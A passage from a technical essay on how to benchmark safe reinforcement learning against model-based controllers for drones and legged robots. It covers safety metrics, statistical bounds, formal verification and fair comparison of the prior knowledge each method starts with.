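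Keeping the test disturbances secret is a problem for robust control methods, which need the bound $\mathbb D$ in advance. If the designer of a robust MPC controller has to guess the bound, the controller will either be too conservative or lose its guarantee. A suite could solve this by publishing the bound but keeping the individual sequences secret, with new seeds for each official evaluation. An RL designer could use the same bound as a training range.

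Tests inside the bound would then show whether a guarantee holds in practice, and a single violation would mean that the proof, its assumptions or the code is wrong. Tests beyond the bound would show how a controller fails when its assumptions don't hold. A violation there doesn't contradict a guarantee, so the suite should report the two sets of results separately.

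## Measuring safety

A test produces a long record of constraint values, which a published comparison has to reduce to a few numbers. Each of the usual numbers can make a dangerous controller look acceptable.

### Two controllers, four scores

Suppose two controllers each fly the drone 100 times, for 250 steps per flight, under the 2-metre ceiling. Controller P rises 1 centimetre above the ceiling for 5 steps in every flight. Controller Q stays below it in 99 flights, but in the remaining flight it climbs to 3 metres and spends 200 steps above the ceiling.

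| Measure | P | Q | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in violation | 2% | 0.8% | the size of violations, and whether they cluster in a few flights |
| Share of episodes with any violation | 100% | 1% | the length and size of violations |
| Worst violation | 1 cm | 1 m | how often violations happen |
| Mean episodic cost, at 1 per step in violation | 5 | 2 | the same as share of time |

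Q scores better than P on three of the four measures, but only Q would hit a roof 30 centimetres above the ceiling. An engineer could fix P by setting its planning ceiling one centimetre lower.

The worst violation would expose Q, but it depends on the number of flights, because more flights give more chances of a bad one. The worst violations reported in two papers are comparable only if both tests used the same number of flights.

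If each step in violation has a cost of 1 and episodes have a fixed length, the mean episodic cost is the share of time in violation multiplied by the number of steps. This does not hold when episodes can end early, and a crash can then lower the cost. If a drone crashes into the roof on its first step in violation and the episode stops there, its cost is 1, which is lower than P's. A suite can prevent this by adding an extra cost for the crash, as *CRAX* does when its two-legged walker falls over.

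The cost can also grow with the severity of the harm. In *HASARD*, a set of safe RL tasks in the video game Doom (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a fall from a greater height incurs a higher cost. Averaging the cost over episodes can still hide a rare bad fall.

For a controller with a safety filter, a suite can also report the share of steps at which the filter changes the proposed input. A low intervention rate may mean that the policy has learned to stay safe or that the filter misses dangerous inputs, so the suite should also report the number of violations. It should include the average size of the correction too, because reducing the thrust from 12 newtons to 11.9 and cutting it to zero each count as one intervention. Yuan and colleagues include several filters in safe-control-gym but report no intervention rates.

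### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

All these measures can describe either the finished controller or the training that produced it. The difference matters most if a real drone has to learn in flight, because a policy that ends up perfectly safe may have crashed the drone hundreds of times during training.

CRAX measures the excess cost during training. Let $\hat C(t)$ be the average episodic cost after $t$ training steps, $d$ the budget, and $T_0$ and $T_1$ the start and end of training. The measure is

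$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat C(t) - d,\; 0\big)\,dt.$$

Suppose the budget is 25, and the average cost is 75 in the first half of training and 20 in the second. The excess is 50 for half of training, or 25 on average, so the measure is 1. Staying below the budget in the second half does not offset the excess in the first half.

Since $\hat C(t)$ is an average, a stage of training in which half the episodes have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 50 adds nothing to the measure. The formula also divides by the length of training, so it gives a rate, but anyone who plans to train on hardware needs the total. In CRAX, 500 million steps make up at least 250,000 episodes of 2,000 steps each, so a score of 1 means a total excess of at least 6.25 million units of cost.

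### A budget that permits disasters

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 2,000 in the remaining 1%. Its mean cost is

$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 2000 = 20,$$

so it passes a budget of 25. At a cost of 1 per step, 2,000 means that the robot spent an entire 2,000-step episode in violation.

The result of testing this policy would depend largely on luck. CRAX averages the cost over 128 evaluation episodes. In 28% of such tests, no disaster would occur and the mean cost would be 0. In another 36%, one disaster would occur and the mean would be about 16. In the remaining 37%, two or more disasters would put the mean above 25, and the policy would fail even though its true mean is within the budget.

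The average cost over the worst 1% of episodes would reveal the problem, since it is 2,000 for this policy. The share of episodes whose cost exceeds some serious level would also reveal it. Both need many more than 128 episodes to estimate well.

Averaged cost is still a standard measure of safety. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (November 2026) presented a method that learns from recorded data without trying anything on the robot. It estimates from which states the robot can still avoid every future violation, which is a much stricter idea of safety than staying within a cost budget. But to compare it with earlier methods, they used their benchmark's usual criterion, which counts a policy as safe if its average cost divided by the limit is at most 1. They acknowledged that this does not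 measure safety at every state.

Their method passed on all 26 tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 test episodes per run. On one task, in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals, the normalised cost averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10 between runs. Because costs cannot be negative, one run must have been at about 1.9 times the limit and the other two close to zero. The task counts as a pass even though one of its three trained policies was clearly unsafe by the paper's own threshold.

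### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that a controller violates its limits in a fraction $p$ of episodes. The probability of seeing no violation in $N$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^N$. If a test finds none, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have had a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

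The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 100 clean flights, the upper bound on the violation rate is 2.95%, so the drone could still cross the ceiling about once in every 34 flights. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand requires 2,995 clean flights. At 5 seconds each, that is over four hours in the air, or about 33 minutes of computing at the laptop speed reported for safe-control-gym's planar quadrotor. If there is a single violation, the number of flights needed rises to about 4,740.

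The method of Keswani and colleagues had an average cost of 0.00 on ten tasks. Each of these tasks had 60 test episodes, 20 from each of three policies. Even if none of the 60 episodes on a task contained a violation, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 4.9% for the three policies together and 14% for any one of them.

The bound assumes independent episodes, and the steps within an episode are not independent, so a hundred flights of 250 steps count as 100 samples, not 25,000. The bound also holds only for the conditions tested. Flights without failures in still air do not bound the failure rate in wind.

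Choosing a controller by its test record also weakens that record as evidence of safety. A controller that fails in 3% of flights has about a 5% chance of completing 100 flights without a failure. If a designer tests 20 such controllers over 100 flights each, the chance that at least one has no failures is 62%. The chosen controller should go through a final test with new seeds.

### Proving safety for every starting state

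Formal verification replaces sampled flights with a calculation that covers every possible flight from a set of starting states, such as every height between 0.9 and 1.1 metres. The software calculates a set that contains every command the neural network could give in those states, and then a set that contains every state the system could reach by the next command. It repeats both steps until the end of the episode. If none of the calculated sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe from every starting state, according to the equations that model the system.

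The calculated sets are usually too large. Suppose the height error is between −1 and 1 metre and the controller removes half of it at each step. After one step, the error is between −0.5 and 0.5. A crude method that ignores how the correction depends on the error would add the range of the correction to the range of the error and get −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its range would be 58 times as wide as at the start, while the true range would be about a thousandth as wide. Better methods account for such dependencies, but some of the excess remains and accumulates.

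The latest results come from a friendly competition whose organisers run all the tools on the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 problems with neural-network controllers. A tool can prove that the controller meets the requirement, find a case in which it fails, or reach no answer. The table shows some results for three of the tools, with computing times.

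| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaches a height of about 1 m and stays there | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | no answer |
| Cart-pole comes to rest in the centre | proved for fewer starting states, 227 s | no answer | not reported |
| Double pendulum, first controller | no answer | proved, 67 s | proved, 14 min |
| Double pendulum, second controller | failure found, 6 s | failure found, 1 s | failure found, under 1 s |
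| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | no answer | not reported | no answer |

The quadrotor model has 12 state variables, and the proofs cover every starting position within 0.4 metres of zero and every starting speed within 0.4 m/s of zero in each direction. JuliaReach could prove the same requirement only for ranges a hundredth as wide.

The cart-pole was harder, although it has only four state variables. CORA had to shrink each variable's starting range to 40% of its original size, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. This is probably because the cart-pole controller acts 500 times in 10 seconds, while the quadrotor controller acts only 50 times in 5 seconds, so the excess builds up over more steps.

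On the double pendulum, the second controller fails when all four state variables start at their highest permitted values. Random tests rarely start near that point. If the controller failed only when all four variables started in the top tenth of their ranges, about one random start in 10,000 would lead to failure. The region that leads to failure is probably larger than this, because CORA, which begins by simulating random runs, also found a failure.

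How a controller is trained affects how easy it is to prove safe. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary RL policy and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points.

A proof holds only for the model it uses, and small details of that model can change the result. Three tools proved that a controller brings a single pendulum into the required range when it sends a new command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails. These proofs cover a gust of wind or a wrong mass only if the equations include them.

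All the networks in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. CRAX policies, with four hidden layers of 32 neurons each, would fit within those limits. The obstacle to verification is CRAX's humanoid robot, which supplies 376 observations, compared with at most 12 controller inputs in the competition, and keeps making and breaking contact with the ground. Sampling is therefore still the only practical option for walking robots. *Closing the Loop* (2026) introduces a newer verifier, CLIPPER, which solves more of the 2025 competition's problems than the previous best method of its type. The 2026 competition used the same 12 problems, and the docking problem remains unsolved.

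### The 2022 constraint experiments

Yuan and colleagues gave methods from both fields increasing amounts of training data on the cart-pole and compared the share of time each spent violating constraints. GP-MPC and a barrier filter with a learned correction both started from a model with wrong parameters, and they needed far fewer examples to reduce their violations than PPO with a safety layer, which started with no model. After training, all three spent a similar share of time in violation.

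Ordinary PPO also violated the limits less as it trained, although its reward didn't account for them. This is probably because a well-balanced pole stays within most of the limits anyway. PPO never did as well as GP-MPC or the barrier filter.

These results give only the share of time, not the size of the remaining violations or whether they were spread over many episodes or concentrated in a few.

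The second experiment was the "impossible" tracking task described earlier, whose reference path lies partly outside the limits. Yuan and colleagues added a linear MPC controller with the wrong parameters for comparison. GP-MPC stayed within the limits, while PPO with a safety layer reduced violations but did not reliably prevent them.

A task whose reference goes outside the safety limits needs two scores, one for tracking error and one for the share of time in violation. Suppose the reference swings 1 metre to each side in a sine wave and the limits are at 0.8 metres. A controller that follows the reference perfectly violates the limits 41% of the time. One that follows it up to the limit and stays there until the reference comes back has no violations and a root mean square error of 9 centimetres. One that never leaves the centre also has no violations, but its error is 71 centimetres.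 The share of time in violation is the same for the last two controllers, and ranking by tracking error alone would put the first one on top.

### CRAX: eight tasks and a budget of 25

The largest of these comparisons within safe RL is CRAX, from June 2026. It has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty.

| Task | Robot | Unsafe event | Level 1 → Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: reach a series of targets | sphere | touching or entering hazards | 12 → 20 hazards |
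| Push: push a block to a target | sphere | touching or entering hazards | target still → moving |
| Circle: orbit a point | sphere | leaving the arena or entering hazards | arena shrinks, 0 → 2 hazards |
| Reach: touch a target | two-part arm | arm over a hazard | 4 → 10 hazards |
| Velocity: run forward | humanoid | exceeding a speed limit | 1.41 → 0.71 m/s |
| Height: move under a low ceiling | humanoid | rising too high | 1.30 → 1.00 m |
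| Pathway: walk along a path | two-legged walker | stepping into hazards | gaps of up to 6 m → 2 m |
| Lift: walk on fewer feet | six-legged spider | a restricted foot touching the floor | 2 → 4 restricted feet |

The developers trained eight methods for 500 million steps on every task and level, with ten random seeds each. PPO ignores the cost, and PPOCost subtracts it from the reward. PPOLag uses the plain Lagrangian method, and PPOPID uses the PID version. PPOSauté gives the policy its remaining budget as an observation. P3O increases a penalty as long as the cost is too high. FOCOPS bounds the expected cost and limits how far each update can change the policy. CRPO improves the reward when the cost is within budget and reduces the cost otherwise.

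A method is safe on a task if its mean episodic cost is below 25. It wins the task if it has the highest reward of all the safe methods. The table lists the methods from most often safe to least often safe. The counts for Levels 1, 2 and 3 are each out of eight tasks.

| Method | Tasks on which it was safe, by level | Safe overall | Wins, by level | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 7, 8, 8 | 96% | 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
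| FOCOPS | 6, 7, 7 | 83% | 1, 2, 3 | 6 |
| PPOPID | 8, 4, 7 | 79% | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| P3O | 5, 6, 6 | 71% | 2, 3, 3 | 8 |
| CRPO | 6, 5, 3 | 58% | 1, 2, 0 | 3 |
| PPOCost | 7, 3, 2 | 50% | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | 3, 2, 1 | 25% | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| PPO | 2, 1, 0 | 12% | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |

No method was best in both safety and number of first-place rankings. PPOLag was safe in 23 of the 24 settings but ranked first in only two, while P3O ranked first in eight but was unsafe in seven.

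The safe percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Most of these methods are designed to bring the cost up to the budget, so they often end slightly above or below it. On the easiest Goal task, FOCOPS had the highest reward of the constrained methods, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was just over the budget of 25, so PPOLag won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Raising the threshold by 10%, to 27.5, would make PPOPID safe in every setting instead of 79% of them, and CRPO safe in 88% instead of 58%. PPO's percentage would barely change, because most of its costs are far above the budget.

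Some methods were safe because they barely moved. On the hardest Lift task, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 15.6, while all the methods that met the budget earned between 0.0 and 0.1, and P3O won with 0.1. FOCOPS was safe at every level of the humanoid's Velocity task, but at the easiest level it earned less than a tenth of PPOLag's reward. The percentage of safe policies should therefore count only those that reach some minimum reward.

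When the developers replaced the usual observations with small camera images on three tasks, every method earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the budget. On the other five tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, including PPO without any constraint.

The training-violation scores separate methods that look similar at the end of training. P3O learned quickly and had the highest average reward during training of the four methods compared. But it exceeded the budget most on every task except Circle, and on the Velocity task its average excess was more than the whole budget. PPOLag and PPOPID also exceeded the budget on Velocity during training, although all three met it at the end. P3O's speed makes it a reasonable choice for training in simulation, but its violations probably make it a poor choice for training on a real robot.

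### Seeds and settings

Testing a policy more often shows how good that policy is. It does not show whether the same method would produce a good policy again, which requires new training runs with different seeds. The usual 95% interval for the mean of $n$ runs is

$$\bar x \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean score, $s$ the standard deviation between runs, and $t$ a factor that allows for the uncertainty in $s$. The factor is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. For the simulated car of Keswani and colleagues, this interval would extend to a normalised cost of about 3.4, far above the limit of 1. Three runs can't establish that the method is safe on that task.

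The CRAX seed study used 20 seeds for every method on the eight easiest tasks. The interval narrowed most over the first five seeds, from about 90% of the mean on either side to 22%. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on Goal and Circle but still around 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway.

A narrow interval from a few seeds can also arise by chance. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A reader who saw only those three runs could not have known that the interval was too narrow.

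Running more seeds does not make a comparison fair if the settings favour one method. PPO's clip setting limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. At 0.3, the objective gives no further gain for moving the probability beyond 0.7 to 1.3 times its old value, and at 0.1 the range is 0.9 to 1.1. The main CRAX comparison used 0.3, a default that came from tasks without constraints.

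In a separate test on the easiest Push task, lowering the setting to 0.1 raised PPOLag's reward from 25 to 81, PPOPID's from 31 to 81 and P3O's from 34 to 82. FOCOPS, which does not use the setting, had won this task in the main comparison with a reward of 50. Costs stayed within about one unit of the budget, so a setting unrelated to safety changed which method looked best at safe RL.

FOCOPS also improved, to 71, when the developers relaxed its own limit on policy changes and trained it for longer. Each test used three seeds. Random variation between seeds could easily explain the difference between 71 and 81, but it can't explain the jump from 25 to 81.

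## Comparing controllers that start with different knowledge

Changing a single PPO setting changed the ranking in CRAX, even though all the methods had the same information. Comparisons between control and RL have the larger problem that the methods also start with different knowledge. GP-MPC starts with equations of motion, while PPO starts with a random neural network and may practise for millions of simulated steps. If GP-MPC flies better, the reason could be the method or the equations.

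### What the equations were worth in 2022

Yuan and colleagues made this comparison on two tasks, balancing the cart-pole and flying the planar quadrotor around a 1-metre-radius circle. They tested LQR with the correct parameters, LQR and GP-MPC with the same wrong parameters, and also PPO and SAC. All five could do both tasks, although the quadrotor oscillated slowly around its path under PPO and SAC.

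They then plotted the root mean square error against the amount of training data. PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated data, or 50,000 steps at 50 commands a second, to match the error GP-MPC had before it learned anything. GP-MPC reached its best performance with roughly a tenth of that data or less. PPO and SAC eventually did about as well on the cart-pole. On the quadrotor, PPO could match GP-MPC, but its training was less stable.

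Yuan and colleagues conclude that learning-based control is orders of magnitude more data-efficient than model-free RL, but attribute this largely to GP-MPC's reasonable prior model. GP-MPC's error before training measures what the prior model and the optimiser contribute, and only the improvement after that comes from learning. An RL policy that learned a correction to LQR's commands would have a similar starting point, so comparing it with GP-MPC would reveal more about the effect of learning.

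The value of the equations also depends on how wrong their parameters were. "Overestimated by 150%" probably means 1.5 times the true values, not 2.5, because the plots label the wrong-parameter controller "LQR" with a superscript of 150%, and the group's earlier review used parameters that were 50% too high. GP-MPC's head start would be more impressive if the parameters were 2.5 times the true values.

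### Simulated data or prior knowledge?

A second of simulated flight can stand for two different things, and the 2022 result looks different in each case.

If the simulator stands in for the real drone, GP-MPC has a large practical advantage, because every simulated second represents flight time that uses battery and risks a crash. A thousand seconds is only 17 minutes of flight, but an untrained policy would spend much of it crashing.

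If the simulator is the designer's own model, used to train a policy before it flies a real drone, extra seconds of training data are very easy to generate. But the simulator's code contains the drone's mass, inertia and thrust, so RL relies on prior knowledge just as MPC does. In this case the 2022 experiment favoured RL, because PPO and SAC trained with the correct parameters while GP-MPC planned with the wrong ones. A fair experiment would train PPO in a simulator with the same wrong parameters and test both controllers on the true system.

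According to Reiter and colleagues, engineers use MPC where measurements are scarce and expensive but a suitable model exists, while RL succeeds where they can generate plenty of training data. A benchmark that fixes the amount of data therefore partly determines which method will do better.

The amount of data is also a poor indicator of computing time. In Yuan and colleagues' repository, retraining the Gaussian process models for the earlier review takes about 30 minutes on a laptop, although they use only 80 seconds of flight data. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) trained PPO for 200 million steps, or about 46 days of flight at 50 commands a second. That also took about 30 minutes, but on a graphics processor.

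### Three advantages for RL

Kunapuli and colleagues thought many comparisons had favoured RL. They compared PPO with geometric control, a standard quadrotor method that needs no optimisation in flight. Its outer loop calculates the acceleration that would correct the position error, and its inner loop tilts the drone to produce that acceleration. Both loops use proportional-derivative feedback, and the formulas include the drone's mass and inertia.

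In earlier work, they found three differences in how researchers treated RL and geometric controllers. The first was the objective. RL training maximises a reward, but engineers often tune a geometric controller by hand until it flies well enough. The second was the training task. Researchers can train an RL policy on the paths it will have to fly, but they often tune a geometric controller's gains while the drone hovers, when a bad gain is less likely to damage it.

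The third was information about where the target would go next. A geometric controller can use it through feedforward terms, which add the target's own acceleration to the command. For the vertical drone, such a controller might be

$$T = m\big(g + \ddot z_d - 16\,(z - z_d) - 8\,(\dot z - \dot z_d)\big),$$

where $z_d$ is the target height. Suppose the target moves up and down by 0.5 metres in a sine wave with a period of 3.1 seconds. With $\ddot z_d$ in the formula, the drone can follow it exactly. Without it, the feedback has to produce the acceleration from an error, and the drone ends up swinging 10 centimetres to either side of its target.

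Earlier papers favored RL to different degrees. Kunapuli and colleagues list seven RL papers, four of which compare RL with a geometric controller. None of the four tuned the geometric controller for the task objective. Only the paper on a method called DATT had all three problems, and even its geometric controller had some feedforward. In the other three, RL also trained on hovering and also had no information about the upcoming path, so its only listed advantage was the tuning.

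### The corrected comparison

Kunapuli and colleagues gave both methods the same reward. Per second, it is

$$r = 15\,e^{-\|e_p\|/\delta} - 4\,|e_\psi| - 0.05\,\|e_v\| - 0.01\,\|e_\omega\|,$$

where the errors $e$ are in position, heading, velocity and rotation speed, and $\delta$ is a tolerance in metres. PPO trains a neural network to maximise this reward. For the geometric controller, Bayesian optimisation chooses eight gains. Under the classification of Schoellig and colleagues, this kind of tuning is itself learning-based control, so the fair version of the classical baseline is no longer entirely classical.

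Both methods optimised their controllers on the same family of random looping paths, with starting positions up to half a metre off in each direction. Both controllers received the next ten points of the path. Kunapuli and colleagues then tested each controller in 1,000 simulated flights per task. They used an ordinary quadrotor and one with a rigid arm, where the tip of the arm had to follow the path.

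| Vehicle | Controller | Position error | Heading error | Reward (maximum 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | RL | 0.119 m | 0.274 rad | 14.20 |
| Quadrotor | geometric | 0.158 m | 0.483 rad | 13.45 |
| Quadrotor with arm | RL | 0.118 m | 0.487 rad | 13.62 |
| Quadrotor with arm | geometric | 0.136 m | 0.405 rad | 13.79 |

The paper concludes that geometric control does better on reward, but its figures show this only for the drone with the arm. On the ordinary quadrotor, RL did better on all three measures, and the geometric controller was also less consistent. Its position error had a standard deviation of 0.20 metres across flights, which was larger than the average error, so a minority of bad flights probably raised the average.

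The errors over time are more informative than the averages. RL corrected the initial error faster but then stayed slightly off the path. The geometric controller took longer, but its typical error then fell to zero.

With such a pattern, the length of the test can determine which controller scores better. Suppose one controller is 50 centimetres off for 0.3 seconds and 5 centimetres off from then on, while another is 50 centimetres off for 0.6 seconds and then exactly on target. In a 5-second test, the first has the lower root mean square error, at 13 centimetres compared with 17. In a one-minute test, the second has the lower error, at 5.0 centimetres compared with 6.1.

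The shared reward isn't neutral either. A steady offset of 2 centimetres lowers the reward by 0.37 points when the tolerance is 0.8 metres, and by 2.7 points when it is 0.1 metres. Kunapuli and colleagues started RL training at the wider tolerance and halved it every 50 million steps, because they found that this helped the policy to be agile without a large steady offset. The schedule is a sensible design choice, but a comparison should count it as tuning.

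### Which advantage mattered most

Kunapuli and colleagues removed the advantages one at a time on the drone with the arm to see the effect of each. Hand-tuning the geometric controller raised its position error from 14 to 17 centimetres. Optimising it for hovering instead of path following raised the error to 15 centimetres. The same change in RL's training raised RL's error from 12 to 17 centimetres.

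Removing the upcoming path hurt performance far more, and it hurt RL even more than geometric control. The two methods compare quite differently across the four possible pairings.

| Who receives the upcoming path | RL error | Geometric control error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 cm | 14 cm |
| Only RL | 12 cm | 32 cm |
| Only geometric control | 41 cm | 14 cm |
| Neither | 41 cm | 32 cm |

A researcher could use these results to present RL as nearly three times as accurate as geometric control, or the reverse. Some earlier papers replaced the feedforward terms with an integral term, but here the geometric controller performed slightly worse with an integral term than with neither. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that integral terms are sensitive to the automatically chosen gains.

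The tracking task in safe-control-gym resembles the third row, because only the MPC controllers receive the target's upcoming positions. PPO may therefore struggle to match GP-MPC on the quadrotor partly because it lacks this information. Adding the next few target positions to the observations could fix this.

### Catching a ball

Kunapuli and colleagues also tested a task that rewards speed. The drone with the arm had to catch a thrown ball at a set height, in a time determined by the throw. They used controllers optimised for hovering after a large initial error, including one RL policy that observed the arm's tip and another that observed only the centre of mass, as the geometric controller does.

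| Time to catch | RL, arm's tip | RL, centre of mass | Geometric control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 s | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 s | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 s | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 s | 99% | 94% | 97% |

The second RL policy improves the experiment because it observed the drone in the same way as the geometric controller. It still caught about twice as many of the faster balls, so the choice of observation can't be the main reason for the gap. Kunapuli and colleagues suggest that using two nested loops limits very agile movement.

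That may be right, but none of the controllers had been optimised for catching. By the paper's argument about training tasks, the geometric controller might improve if its gains were chosen for catches within a second. With only eight gains, it can adapt less than a neural network can, so I think RL could keep some of its lead.

### Wrong masses and missing motors

Domain randomisation is usually used in RL, but Kunapuli and colleagues applied it to both methods. During optimisation, they varied the ordinary quadrotor's mass, inertia and thrust over a range of 0%, 20% or 40%. They tested every controller on the 20% range.

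| Range during optimisation | RL reward | RL position error | Geometric reward | Geometric position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.35 | 0.124 m | 12.01 | 0.163 m |
| 20% | 13.56 | 0.119 m | 12.16 | 0.161 m |
| 40% | 13.51 | 0.113 m | 11.83 | 0.216 m |

RL was more robust to variation between drones. Without randomisation, its reward was 0.85 points lower than on the standard drone, compared with 1.44 points lower for the geometric controller. Randomising over the 20% range improved both rewards by similar small amounts. The difference was clearest with the 40% range, where RL's position error fell slightly and the geometric controller's rose by a third. The geometric controller's eight gains can do little to compensate for a wrong mass in its formula.

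The ranking reversed when the simulator used to optimise the controllers omitted motor delays and thrust limits. Kunapuli and colleagues optimised one set of controllers on a rigid drone whose motors respond instantly, and another on a drone with these delays and limits. They tested both sets with the delays and limits included.

| Controller | Optimised on | Reward | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
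| RL | simple physics | 2.94 | 0.856 m |
| RL | realistic physics | 13.05 | 0.164 m |
| Geometric | simple physics | 12.71 | 0.234 m |
| Geometric | realistic physics | 12.60 | 0.183 m |

The RL policy trained in the simple simulator had probably learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which real motors cannot follow. The geometric controller hardly depended on the simulator because most of its prior knowledge is built into its formulas. These results support treating the training simulator as prior knowledge, since an error in the simulator harmed RL more than a wrong mass harmed the geometric controller.

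All of these tests took place in simulation, on two similar vehicles, and Kunapuli and colleagues did not rerun the earlier papers' experiments. The exact size of the gap between RL and geometric control may not carry over to other robots, but the evidence that unequal information can create a large gap is much stronger.

### What to equalise and what to declare

The comparison can't be completely equal, because PPO can't use an equation of motion directly, and withholding it from MPC would test a controller that nobody would build. A reasonable rule is to equalise anything both methods can use and report the remaining differences.

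| Item | What a paper should report | Same for every method? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior model | equations, assumed and true parameters, and any simulator used for training | no |
| Training data | seconds of flight, with the designer's simulator counted separately from the test system | compare at several amounts |
| Objective | the formula, and any changes to it during training | yes, for scoring |
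| Tuning | settings tried, steps simulated and adjustments made by hand | the same budget |
| Future reference | how many upcoming points the controller receives | yes |
| Control frequency | commands per second and the type of command | no, if the suite simulates delays |
| Computing time | training time, slowest command and machine | the same machine |

Tuning is the hardest item to equalise because some trials need far more simulation than others. Testing one set of gains on 1,000 five-second flights takes 250,000 steps at 50 commands a second, while one of the PPO training runs took 200 million steps. An engineer given the same number of steps could therefore try 800 sets of gains for every PPO run, but if both methods were given the same number of trials, PPO would use 800 times as much simulation.

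More trials also raise the best score by luck. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 trials is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above. A final test with new seeds removes this gain, but it does not help a method whose designer stopped tuning before finding good settings. Papers should report the score after different amounts of tuning, at least for the main methods.

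The count will still miss some knowledge. An engineer who has flown drones for ten years may choose good weights on the first try, and an RL researcher may reuse settings that other groups spent months finding. Starting every method from its published defaults would make this knowledge easier to see, but it would favour methods whose defaults came from similar robots.

### Separate tracks

A benchmark suite could sort methods into tracks by prior knowledge, for example exact equations, equations with wrong parameters, and no equations. Each track would then rank only methods that start with similar information. An engineer who knows her drone's equations but not its mass could use the track that matches her situation.

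Boundaries between controllers with different prior knowledge would be hard to defend. The overview by Schoellig and colleagues includes policies that learn by imitating an MPC controller. Such a policy needs only observations in flight, but its training data came from a controller that used the drone's equations of motion. Domain randomisation also builds in prior knowledge, because training a policy on masses between 0.9 and 1.1 kg gives it an approximate value for the drone's mass.

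Separate tracks also prevent the comparison that motivated a shared suite. If GP-MPC and PPO are never ranked together, nobody learns how much data would make up for not knowing the system's equations.

### Curves

Plotting performance against training data and model error answers that question. The earlier hovering controller settles 5 centimetres off target for every 0.1 kg of error in its assumed mass. Suppose an RL policy hovers 30 centimetres off target after 100 seconds of training data and 10 centimetres off after 1,000. The engineer's controller is more accurate than the 100-second policy if she knows the mass to within 0.6 kg, and more accurate than the 1,000-second policy if she knows it to within 0.2 kg.

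Curves take more computing, though the increase can be modest for RL. A single PPO run can supply the whole data curve if the researcher saves the policy during training, so ten seeds need ten runs. GP-MPC needs a new fit for each combination of data amount, model error and seed. Four amounts of data, four model errors and ten seeds require 160 fits, or 80 hours at half an hour each.

A more serious weakness is that "model error" covers different kinds of error. In the experiments by Kunapuli and colleagues, a wrong mass hurt geometric control more than RL, while leaving out motor delays hurt RL more. A suite would need at least one curve for wrong parameters and another for missing physics. The curves may also cross several times, leaving no simple ranking of the controllers.

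### One score

A single score is easy to understand, probably attracts more entrants, and stops designers from choosing the graph that makes their method look best. These are good reasons to use one in a competition designed for a specific use.

A score that combines accuracy and data use needs an exchange rate between them. Suppose controller A has an error of 5 centimetres after 100 seconds of training, and controller B has an error of 3 centimetres after 1,000 seconds. If every 1,000 seconds of data counts as 1 centimetre of error, B wins with a score of 4.0 against 5.1. If every 300 seconds counts as 1 centimetre, A wins with 5.3 against 6.3. The right rate depends on whether the data come from a simulation on a laptop or from a real drone that might crash. The weight given to data can decide the ranking, as it did in the 2022 competition, where the efficiency points changed the winner.

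Curves are the best default for research, with each method's prior knowledge stated beside its line. Tracks can then be filters on the same results instead of separate contests. Even a small version would improve on most current comparisons. It could use two amounts of data and three models: one that is correct, one with the wrong mass, and one that leaves out the motor delay.
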